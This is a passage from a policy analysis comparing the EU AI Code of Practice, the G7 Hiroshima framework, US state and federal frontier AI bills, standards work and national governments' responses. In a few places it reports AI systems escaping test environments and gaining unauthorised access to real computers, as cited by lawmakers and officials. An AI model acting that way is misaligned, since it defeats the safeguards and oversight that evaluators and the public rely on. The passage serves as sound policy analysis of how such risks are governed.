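The guidelines have the same limits as the Hiroshima process. They recommend that developers test their models with red teams, but don't specify how many tasks the red team should attempt or what result would be too dangerous. Japan's AI Safety Institute published more practical guides in September 2024, one on what to evaluate and another on how to organise red teaming. These come closer to a method because they describe how to plan and carry out an exercise. However, they do not set a common test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and companies are free to ignore them.

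### Clauses that recognise other regimes

A lawmaker can also use a foreign method without copying it, by accepting proof that a company has complied with it. Such a clause would be much stronger evidence that the Code serves as an international template than similar wording would be, because it would give companies outside Europe a legal reason to follow the Code.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies would not have had to prepare similar documents twice, but California would have depended on reports that only the EU's AI Office can read and on decisions by EU officials who have no duty to protect Californians.

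SB 53 has no such clause. It lets California's emergency office accept compliance only with equivalent federal rules, and only for incident reports. New York's new office can likewise approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk. An incident report to the EU's AI Office would not meet either state's requirements, even if it contained the same facts and arrived sooner.

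South Korea's act has a clause that lets companies meet their duties on *high-impact AI*, such as systems used in health care or hiring, through equivalent measures taken under other laws. The clause was written with other Korean laws in mind, such as those on medical devices, and does not apply to the duties on the largest models.

The laws do leave limited room for the Code. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A company that has signed the Code could cite it as an example of good practice. But the law requires only a description, so a company could also say that it follows only its own policy and some American guidance. To enforce the law, the attorney general would have to show that the description was false or missing, not that the company had chosen the wrong standards.

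### From state laws to a federal bill

Federal lawmakers also started from the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblower protection into national ones, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The auditing rules probably came from Illinois, the third state with a law on frontier developers, because New York had dropped its audits.

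The draft would also have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this ban could override all three state laws the draft drew on. By December, however, Congress was considering three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

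| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill, not law | Introduced 3 December, not law | Discussion draft, not law |
| Who checks the model or the developer | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
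| Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Mainly the developer and its assessor; no binding federal safety standards | The government, which must approve each release | The government, which sets safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The most detailed text is the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. It covers models above 10^26 operations and repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It also adds cyber weapons to the list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This matters for a model like Alder's, because a model that helps a person carry out a devastating cyberattack would count.

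The bill sorts developers by size. A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed it. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework was good enough.

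If a company promises to stop only when its model can shut down a whole country's power grid, an auditor can confirm that it kept the promise, but an assessor could object that the limit is far too high. Under the Code, the AI Office has to raise this objection itself.

The assessor would report at least every six months and send the report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The assessment would include models that the company uses only internally. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the company had ignored its warning about the problem. This would give assessors a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them.

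The July text also contains a legal definition of acceptable risk, which the Code lacks. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose an assessor estimates a 1% chance per year that a model causes an attack with $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If the model brings customers $5 billion in benefits, its safeguards are adequate, and they would be even if the chance of an attack were 10%.

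Another assessor might count only the benefits that customers could not get from models already on sale. If those benefits were worth $100 million, the same model would fail. The definition doesn't specify which benefits to count, so assessors could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. It also allows more risk for more useful models, and the people who would suffer from an attack may not be the ones who benefit. Birch, the invented developer that holds back a model if its risk might reach 1%, applies the same limit regardless of commercial success.

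The bill requires each prospective assessor to submit a plan with its proposed "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the government may license the assessor only if every part of the plan is adequate. Two companies with the same assessor would probably face similar tests, which would make their results easier to compare than those of most signatories to the Code. Companies with different assessors might face different tests, unless the government made the tests uniform through its power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

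Like California's law, the bill does not require forecasts of risk tiers or cover harmful manipulation. Developers would have to describe how they incorporate widely accepted international approaches, so they could cite the Code, but following it would not count as compliance.

### Licences and government evaluators

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing a model, whereas a signatory of the Code decides for itself whether to release one. This would in effect make the government responsible for a common threshold, since officials who approved one model and refused a similar one would have to explain the difference. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December, so Congress has had little time to examine it.

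Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. If the same officials ran the same tests at OpenAI and Google, they could compare the results directly. Of all the texts discussed here, the Act would come closest to a common method within one country, because it could cover how risk is measured and how much is acceptable, as well as procedure.

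The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials could use this power to slow the arrival of more dangerous models, for instance by limiting the share of a company's research that AI systems may do without people. The Code's requirement to forecast risk tiers serves a different purpose, since it has signatories estimate when such models will arrive.

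The sponsors presented the bill as a response to events in the United States. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three sponsors mentioned the EU in their statements on the outline. Beyer called the outline a roadmap towards a safer AI future "for the country and the world", so supporters may come to see the bill itself as an international template.

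Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, and the bill has only one Republican sponsor. For the next year or two, the American requirements most likely to shape companies' assessments are state rules and whatever the administration asks of developers directly.

### The standards route

Technical standards could spread a method without any country having to copy another's law. According to the Code's fourth recital, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories may be able to use international standards where they cover the same matters as the safety chapter. For example, a company that follows a recognised standard for protecting computer systems might use it for part of its security duties, but not to show that its model is unable to help with a biological weapon.

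The best-known international standard on AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Auditors can certify that a company has such a system. The related standard ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing an AI system's effects on people and society.

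All three standards can apply to a company that develops general-purpose models, but none contains a test of dangerous capabilities. Two certified developers could use different tasks, give their testers different tools, and set different limits. The standards resemble the Hiroshima framework in this respect, but they have the advantage that an outside auditor checks whether the management system exists.

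ISO and IEC have specified how to measure some kinds of AI performance. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers systems that sort things into classes, such as a filter that separates spam from ordinary email. Testing a spam filter is much easier than testing whether a model would help a terrorist, because testers know the right answer for each email and can count the mistakes, while they have no comparable set of right answers for the terrorism question.

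The closest work to the Code's subject is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that includes projects on red teaming and on the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts. A good red teaming standard could specify how testers record their attempts, how much time they get, and whether they work with the safeguards on or off. That would make companies' results easier to compare, but it would not by itself specify the tasks or set the level at which a result is too dangerous.

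### European standards and general-purpose models

A harmonised European standard for general-purpose models would carry more legal weight than the Code. Developers who followed it would be presumed to conform with the law, so regulators would have to prove that they had broken it. A developer reluctant to sign the Code, like Meta, might prefer a standard because it could show compliance without signing.

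The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, and expected the first to appear in 2026. But all ten areas concern high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as hiring and medical devices. The Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, but the current programme does not include any.

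Some of this work may still be useful. For example, a standard on accuracy could establish how to report a margin of error, which a developer could apply to a hacking test with 20 simulated networks. Most of the standards, however, assume that a system has a known purpose. A company that builds software to screen job applications can check how often it rejects qualified people, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to look for abilities that nobody planned and for users who conceal what they want.

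European and international standards can also differ. An agreement with ISO lets CEN adopt international standards in full, and the Commission prefers to use them where they fit. But the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will still have more work to do in Europe.

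If ISO and IEC agreed on how to test models for a severe risk such as cyberattacks, their standard could enter several legal systems at once. Signatories might rely on it under the Code, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it, Californian developers would have to describe how they incorporate international standards, and Japan could refer to it in its guidelines. But experts from many national bodies have to agree on each standard, which often takes three years or more, and the abilities of AI models can change greatly in that time. The committees would probably do better to standardise how testers choose, run and report their tests, and put the test tasks in an annex that they can update quickly.

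## How governments outside the two instruments have responded

Many governments support the Hiroshima process, but few have changed how developers assess their models as a result. The Code has no comparable group of supporting governments outside the EU, and its best-known foreign critic is the United States, home to six of the seven large developers that signed it. In autumn 2026 several governments called for a new international body on AI safety, but they apparently did not propose that it use either instrument as its method.

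Governments have responded in five main ways, and some have responded in more than one.

| Response | What it looks like | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing without applying | The government praises an instrument or joins a group that supports it, but does not require anyone to use it | United Kingdom, United States and most of the Friends Group, for the Hiroshima framework |
| Taking part through companies | Companies report or sign by their own choice | United States, for both instruments; India, for the Hiroshima framework |
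| Staying silent | The government's main texts on AI governance mention neither instrument | China |
| Objecting | Officials criticise the instrument or the kind of rules it belongs to | United States, for the Code |
| Building an alternative | The government sets up or proposes another method or institution | China, Canada, Finland and Norway |

### The Friends Group and what its members promise

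The widest official support comes from the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan's then prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 57 countries and one region, the EU, by October 2025 in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and Bogen and colleagues gave the same figure in January 2026. Membership then grew to 66 in March and to 69 countries plus the EU in August.

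Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group commits a government to very little. A member does not have to pass a law, adopt the OECD's questions or ask its companies to file reports. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, Kishida said at the launch that members would work to implement the G7's guiding principles and the Hiroshima code of conduct. The action plan that members adopted in Tokyo in March describes the group more loosely, as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the HAIP" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls the underlying framework a voluntary set of principles.

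The action plan consists mainly of workshops, seminars, training courses and web pages. Only four governments (Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore) lead any of the projects, and companies and international organisations run most of the rest. The project closest to assessing severe risk was a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI, which SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned for the first half of 2026. Another project compares the Hiroshima process with other governance frameworks. Its leaders are Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media development authority and Fayston Preparatory School, the South Korean school that has filed two Hiroshima reports.

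Attendance also suggests that interest varies a lot. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports that 34 of the 66 members attended the Tokyo meeting, nine of which sent ministers. Brazil came as an observer. Attending two days of talks takes little effort, and a government might do so for good relations with Japan or access to training programmes without intending to use the reporting framework at home.

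The group can still help the framework spread, because an official who has attended a workshop on it is more likely to think of it when a minister asks for a national AI policy. If a member government asked developers for a Hiroshima report, for instance as a condition of selling AI to its ministries, that would be evidence of the framework spreading. The action plan contains no commitment to do this.

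### American support for reports and opposition to rules

The Trump administration opposed the Code before the drafters had finished it. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the draft as it stood. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published 13 days after the final Code, objected more broadly that too many international efforts on AI had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague "codes of conduct". It listed the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that had proposed governance frameworks.

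Read literally, that complaint could also cover the Hiroshima code of conduct, but the administration has repeatedly joined G7 texts supporting the Hiroshima process. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by CAIDP, an advocacy group in the process's community of partners, lists a leaders' statement from June 2025 and a ministerial declaration from December 2025. In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) commended the revised reporting framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making different approaches to AI risk more coherent.

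An administration that dislikes foreign regulators has good reason to accept the Hiroshima framework and resist the Code. A company decides for itself whether to file a Hiroshima report and what to include, and no official can use the report to delay a model. Under the Code, an American company sends confidential test results to European officials, who can fine it under the AI Act.

American companies' participation is weak evidence of the US government's view. OpenAI and Microsoft have filed Hiroshima reports, and they signed the Code after the US government had objected to it. They sell in Europe, so they have to comply with the AI Act whatever the US government's position.

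President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 mostly concerned international control of AI and the scale of the danger, rather than either instrument. In September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

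By November the tone had softened a little. Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The shift leaves some room for American rules, including the bills before Congress. Neither remark suggests that Trump would accept a foreign or international body with power over American models.

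The administration does seem willing to cooperate on access. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that leaders at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which other countries could use advanced American models. A government with access to a model could test it directly and depend less on the developer's account. But the United States would presumably decide who counts as trusted, and permission to use a model would not necessarily include the version without safeguards that testers need to find out what it can do.

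### British tests in place of a British statute

The United Kingdom helped write the Hiroshima code of conduct and still promotes the process abroad. Its foreign ministry is co-hosting a workshop in Thailand meant to bring Southeast Asian views into the OECD's policy guidance and align them with the Hiroshima process. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026) says the Paris declaration stressed the need for AI systems to be secure. The government's support for the process has had little visible effect at home, since no British organisation has filed a report.

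The United Kingdom also has no law on the most advanced models. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for their developers, but it has not passed any. It relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' agreement. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

When the same team gives several companies' models the same hacking tasks, tools and amount of time, it can compare the results directly. Neither instrument provides such a comparison. The institute is weaker on the threshold of acceptable risk, because it cannot stop a release whatever it finds. It also depends on invitations, and did not receive one to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release.

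The British government has also been selective about international texts. It declined to sign the final declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. Its support for the Hiroshima process is therefore a deliberate choice, although reporting on company practices demands less of a government than a duty to assess models would.

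The institute's methods may have more influence abroad than British law. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government testing bodies from the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and several other places work together. Members have run joint tests to learn how to make their results comparable. In the Paris declaration, G7 ministers planned to bring the network and the OECD into talks on the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", which suggests they did not think the Hiroshima reports were already comparable.

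### China's own framework and its preference for the UN

China has its own guidance on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated with a second version a year later. It covers misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people's beliefs, and, especially in the second version, loss of human control. Each of the Code's four compulsory risks therefore has some counterpart in the framework.

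The overlap between the dangers listed in the Chinese framework and the Code is weak evidence of European influence, because the framework's first version came out ten months before the Code and the same dangers were already familiar from the international AI summits. The methods differ more. The framework's second version proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed, while the Code's risk tiers depend mainly on what a model can do. A very capable model with few users might rank high under the Code and lower under the Chinese framework, though an assessor could give its intelligence enough weight to rank it high there too. The Chinese framework is guidance and does not set a common test or limit for deciding which ranking is correct.

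China's two main international proposals mention neither the Hiroshima process nor the Code. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, published 12 days before the Hiroshima code of conduct, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It calls for equal rights to develop and use AI, a stronger voice for developing countries and discussion within the United Nations. Its main complaint is about obstruction, such as limits on the sale of advanced chips. The Hiroshima framework's voluntary questionnaire does not obstruct any country's development of AI, although Chinese officials could easily have had the G7 in mind when they objected to exclusive groups.

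In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. The action plan that China released with the proposal called for a safety framework based on broad consensus, risk testing, and sharing information about threats. China therefore officially supports common rules, and its dispute with the G7 is largely about which forum should write them. It has not proposed a test for dangerous capabilities that both Chinese and American developers could run.

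China's large developers remain outside both instruments, so a wider method based on either one would at first cover only one of the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models.

Direct talks between the United States and China are another option. Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing would help the two powers in a crisis but would not protect Southeast Asia from the damage. Officials use a hotline after something has gone wrong, so it does not require a shared way of assessing risk before a release.

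### India as host of a Hiroshima event

India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi included a 55-minute session on the Hiroshima framework on 17 February 2026. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants discussed how common reports could support national policies and trust between countries. The OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys co-hosted the session. No Indian ministry was a co-host, so the session is better evidence of Infosys's interest than of a decision by the Indian government.

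The OECD later listed Infosys among the organisations that had pledged to complete version 2.0 of the form. Only two reports have come from India so far, which is few for a country with such a large software industry, though many Indian firms build on models from elsewhere and may not see themselves as developers of advanced AI.

The Indian government set out its own policy in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, which recommend relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures for now, and developing a way of assessing risk that reflects evidence of harm in India. This approach fits the flexible Hiroshima framework better than it fits the Code. For example, an Indian company can report how it tests whether a chatbot gives farmers bad advice in Tamil, and the OECD will publish the report without asking the company to compare that risk with the risk of a cyberattack.

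A method based on evidence of past harm can miss severe risks, because there are no records of the attacks that a more capable model will make possible. This is why the Code has developers write scenarios and test for abilities that criminals have not yet used. India could combine the two approaches, but its guidelines do not require developers to do so.

### What ASEAN has taken from the Hiroshima process

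Governments in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have been among the process's most active supporters outside the G7. Vietnam joined the Friends Group in December 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Ministers from Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia attended the Tokyo meeting. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications says its minister described the country's experience with AI there and called for cooperation on shared challenges. The minister did not promise to adopt the OECD's form.

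The most concrete project maps the Hiroshima code of conduct onto ASEAN's expanded guide to AI governance, which covers generative AI and is also voluntary. Singapore, as chair of ASEAN's working group on AI governance, leads the project with Japan. Officials compare the two texts and note where their recommendations are similar. If both include testing a system before release, for example, a Malaysian firm that follows the ASEAN guide will know that it has covered that part of the Hiroshima code.

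This saves companies effort and shows governments what is missing from their own guidance, but it has the same limit as CeSIA's comparison of the Hiroshima form with EU rules. Two texts can match because both call for testing a system, even if neither specifies the test. ASEAN could go further by agreeing on a few tests in its members' languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in those languages.

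Southeast Asian officials have mostly asked for help putting AI principles into practice. In *From dialogue to delivery*, four OECD staff members report from workshops in Bangkok and Tokyo that this is now harder than defining the principles. Participants wanted to know which policies to start with, how ministries could coordinate and how to adapt the OECD's guidance to their own circumstances. These are sensible priorities for governments whose companies mainly buy or adapt models. The Hiroshima framework's questions for deployers are more useful to them than the Code's rules for developers of new frontier models.

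National policies in the region also differ. Singapore supplements existing laws with voluntary guidance and testing tools such as AI Verify. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025 that classifies systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does. Both countries belong to the Friends Group, but they don't share a common approach to regulating AI or measuring its dangers.

### Do outsiders have a say?

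Phar and Li's advice to ASEAN to build its own governance reflects a wider complaint that most governments have little say in writing international AI rules. This applies to the Hiroshima framework too, because seven rich countries and the EU wrote its code of conduct, and other governments could declare their support only once the text was finished. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, found that the G7 countries were party to all of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

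Whoever writes a method decides whose risks it covers and how much weight they get. Alder, the invented developer introduced earlier, releases a model if it expects less than a 0.5% chance a year of an attack causing €500 million in damage. The attack could hit hospitals in Kenya, where the same damage would be far larger relative to the economy. A Kenyan official might want a lower limit, or one that counts patients instead of euros. A limit chosen by a developer in California and accepted by EU regulators in Brussels would not take that view into account.

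The process's defenders can reply that the Hiroshima framework is not binding and so needs no one's consent. A small group can also act faster. The G7 agreed the code of conduct about five months after the Hiroshima summit, whereas negotiations among more than 190 countries might have taken years and produced something vaguer. The G7 countries are also home to many of the companies whose cooperation any method needs. Bogen and colleagues think the process's place in international governance gives it a particular advantage in building consensus on how to reduce risk.

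Its organisers have also tried to include more countries. One stated aim of the Tokyo meeting was to bring in members from the Global South, and the workshop in Thailand is supposed to collect opinions as well as explain the OECD's principles. But the OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 at the Tokyo meeting, ran it with organisations from seven countries, and launched the final form only ten weeks after the meeting. Most members of the Friends Group therefore had little chance to influence the questions, and organisations in some member countries still cannot file a report.

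The reply is persuasive for the framework as it is, because a voluntary form that mostly describes company practices imposes nothing on Kenya, and officials there can read the reports for free. The reply is much less persuasive for a common method of risk assessment, because a shared limit on acceptable risk would affect people everywhere, including those whose governments had never seen a draft. To turn the framework into such a method, the G7 would need to give other governments a vote on the questions and thresholds, not just an invitation to support them.

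The Code is open to the same criticism only when people propose it as a global standard. The EU has the right to regulate models sold on its own market, and companies from any country could comment on the drafts. But the AI Office answers to European institutions, and if Kenya or Indonesia copied the Code, its government would have no say in the Commission's revisions.

### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

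In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a joint statement at the UN General Assembly urging member states to explore an international institution more ambitious than either instrument, one that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey also signed. The Canadian Press counts 20 signatories including Finland and Norway, while Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, counts 20 besides those two.

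The governments pointed to systems that had got around the safeguards on their tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The Hiroshima process, by contrast, began with generative AI in general. Finland and Norway had both sent ministers to the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting six months earlier, so they presumably see the new institution as an addition to the process rather than a rejection of it.

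In the passages that The Canadian Press quotes, the governments name neither the Hiroshima framework nor the Code. The phrase "capability thresholds" is older than the Code, so using it doesn't show that they borrowed from the Code. The institution would also need thresholds that are the same for every developer, which neither instrument has. For example, one developer's top tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model breaks into 10 of 20 simulated networks, and another's at 15. If a model from each company breaks into 12, only the first company's model has crossed a threshold, although both are equally capable. Governments could not use such differing thresholds to decide when to hold an emergency meeting.

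Verification would be another problem. The best existing evidence is in the Model Reports that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office, and it is unclear whether the AI Act's confidentiality rules would let the Commission share these reports with a new international institution. The institution's founders would have to negotiate access with the EU or get the reports from the developers.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

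In mid-September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed the idea of a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20, a group of major economies that includes China and India, set up the board in 2009 after the financial crisis. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates rules. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and national authorities still supervise the banks.

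Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described a more direct role for the Technology Stability Board. He told reporters on 22 September that it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Financial Stability Board does not do this kind of work for banks. To do it for AI, the Technology Stability Board would need its own testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models, and developers or their governments would have to agree to that access.

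A board that coordinated national regulators could adopt the Code's sequence of steps as a minimum and check whether each country's developers followed it. It might also use the Hiroshima reports to find out who approves releases at each company. A board that tested models itself would have little use for either instrument, but it would need agreed tests and an agreed limit. The reported remarks by Carney and Solomon do not indicate that either instrument would supply the method.

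Progress towards a global tech stability board has been slow. Canada's AI minister, Solomon, spoke to counterparts in the G7 and the G20 in September, but when reporters asked whether Canada was taking a leading role, he suggested that it was not. On 3 December he was still calling for the board to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

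### The G7's preference for existing work

The G7's digital ministers, including the American representative, met online on 20 October to discuss frontier AI, and France published a chair's statement afterwards. According to a Japanese news report on the statement, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the members saw a need for a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They considered setting up a high-level group to connect the G7's existing work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to do so.

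This is the only recent text on international coordination that clearly gives either instrument a role. France listed the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that members could draw on, along with the international measurement network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, and standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC. The Code is not on the list as 春夏冬 reports it, which is unsurprising given that the United States was at the meeting.

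Some of the statement's content is nevertheless close to the Code's. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and misuse for chemical, biological and radiological purposes, and the ministers discussed measures that providers could take before and after putting a model on the market. Most work on severe AI risk covers these dangers, so the G7 may not have drawn on the Code. The overlap still suggests that governments could agree on much of the Code's content more easily than on the Code itself.

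春夏冬 sees an advantage for Japan in reusing existing work, because creating a new institution would reopen the contest over who designs and leads it. That is a fair reading of Japan's interests, and Japan's communications minister told the meeting that the Hiroshima process already serves as a common foundation for AI governance. But the framework does not call for test results, so it could provide only background information to a group responding to a dangerous model, and the G7 would have to get measurements elsewhere.

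### The EU's renewed push after the midterms

The EU supports the Finnish and Norwegian initiative and is still seeking a wider agreement. At a conference in the autumn, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, acknowledged that the US government opposed international regulation because it feared harm to innovation. But she argued that good rules build the trust that innovation depends on, and described the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents that escape their tests.

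After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Commission saw a better chance of a global pact. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Brussels hopes a weakened President Trump and a backlash against technology companies will help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening to discuss global governance but would take time. Virkkunen named the G7, the G20 and the UN as the places to pursue it.

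A friendlier Congress could pass a federal law with assessments similar to those in the Code, which would make a later agreement easier. But the president negotiates for the United States abroad and can veto bills, and Trump still objects to international control, even after the softer remarks about guardrails.

In these statements the Commission's leaders defended the AI Act and asked for international rules, but did not propose the Code as the text of a global pact. Their supporters also treat the Code and international rules as separate matters. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for full enforcement of the Code and, as a separate request, for European support for Canada's board.

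Separating the Code's testing rules from the Code itself may be good tactics. An American negotiator who could never accept "the EU Code" might accept its rules on how testers should draw out a model's abilities and report their results, especially if the rules came from the measurement network, which includes the United States. The G7's planned talks on comparing risk assessments would be an obvious place to try this. France started those talks under its G7 presidency, but the United States takes over in 2027. The government that has objected most to the Code will then have the most influence over whether the talks continue.
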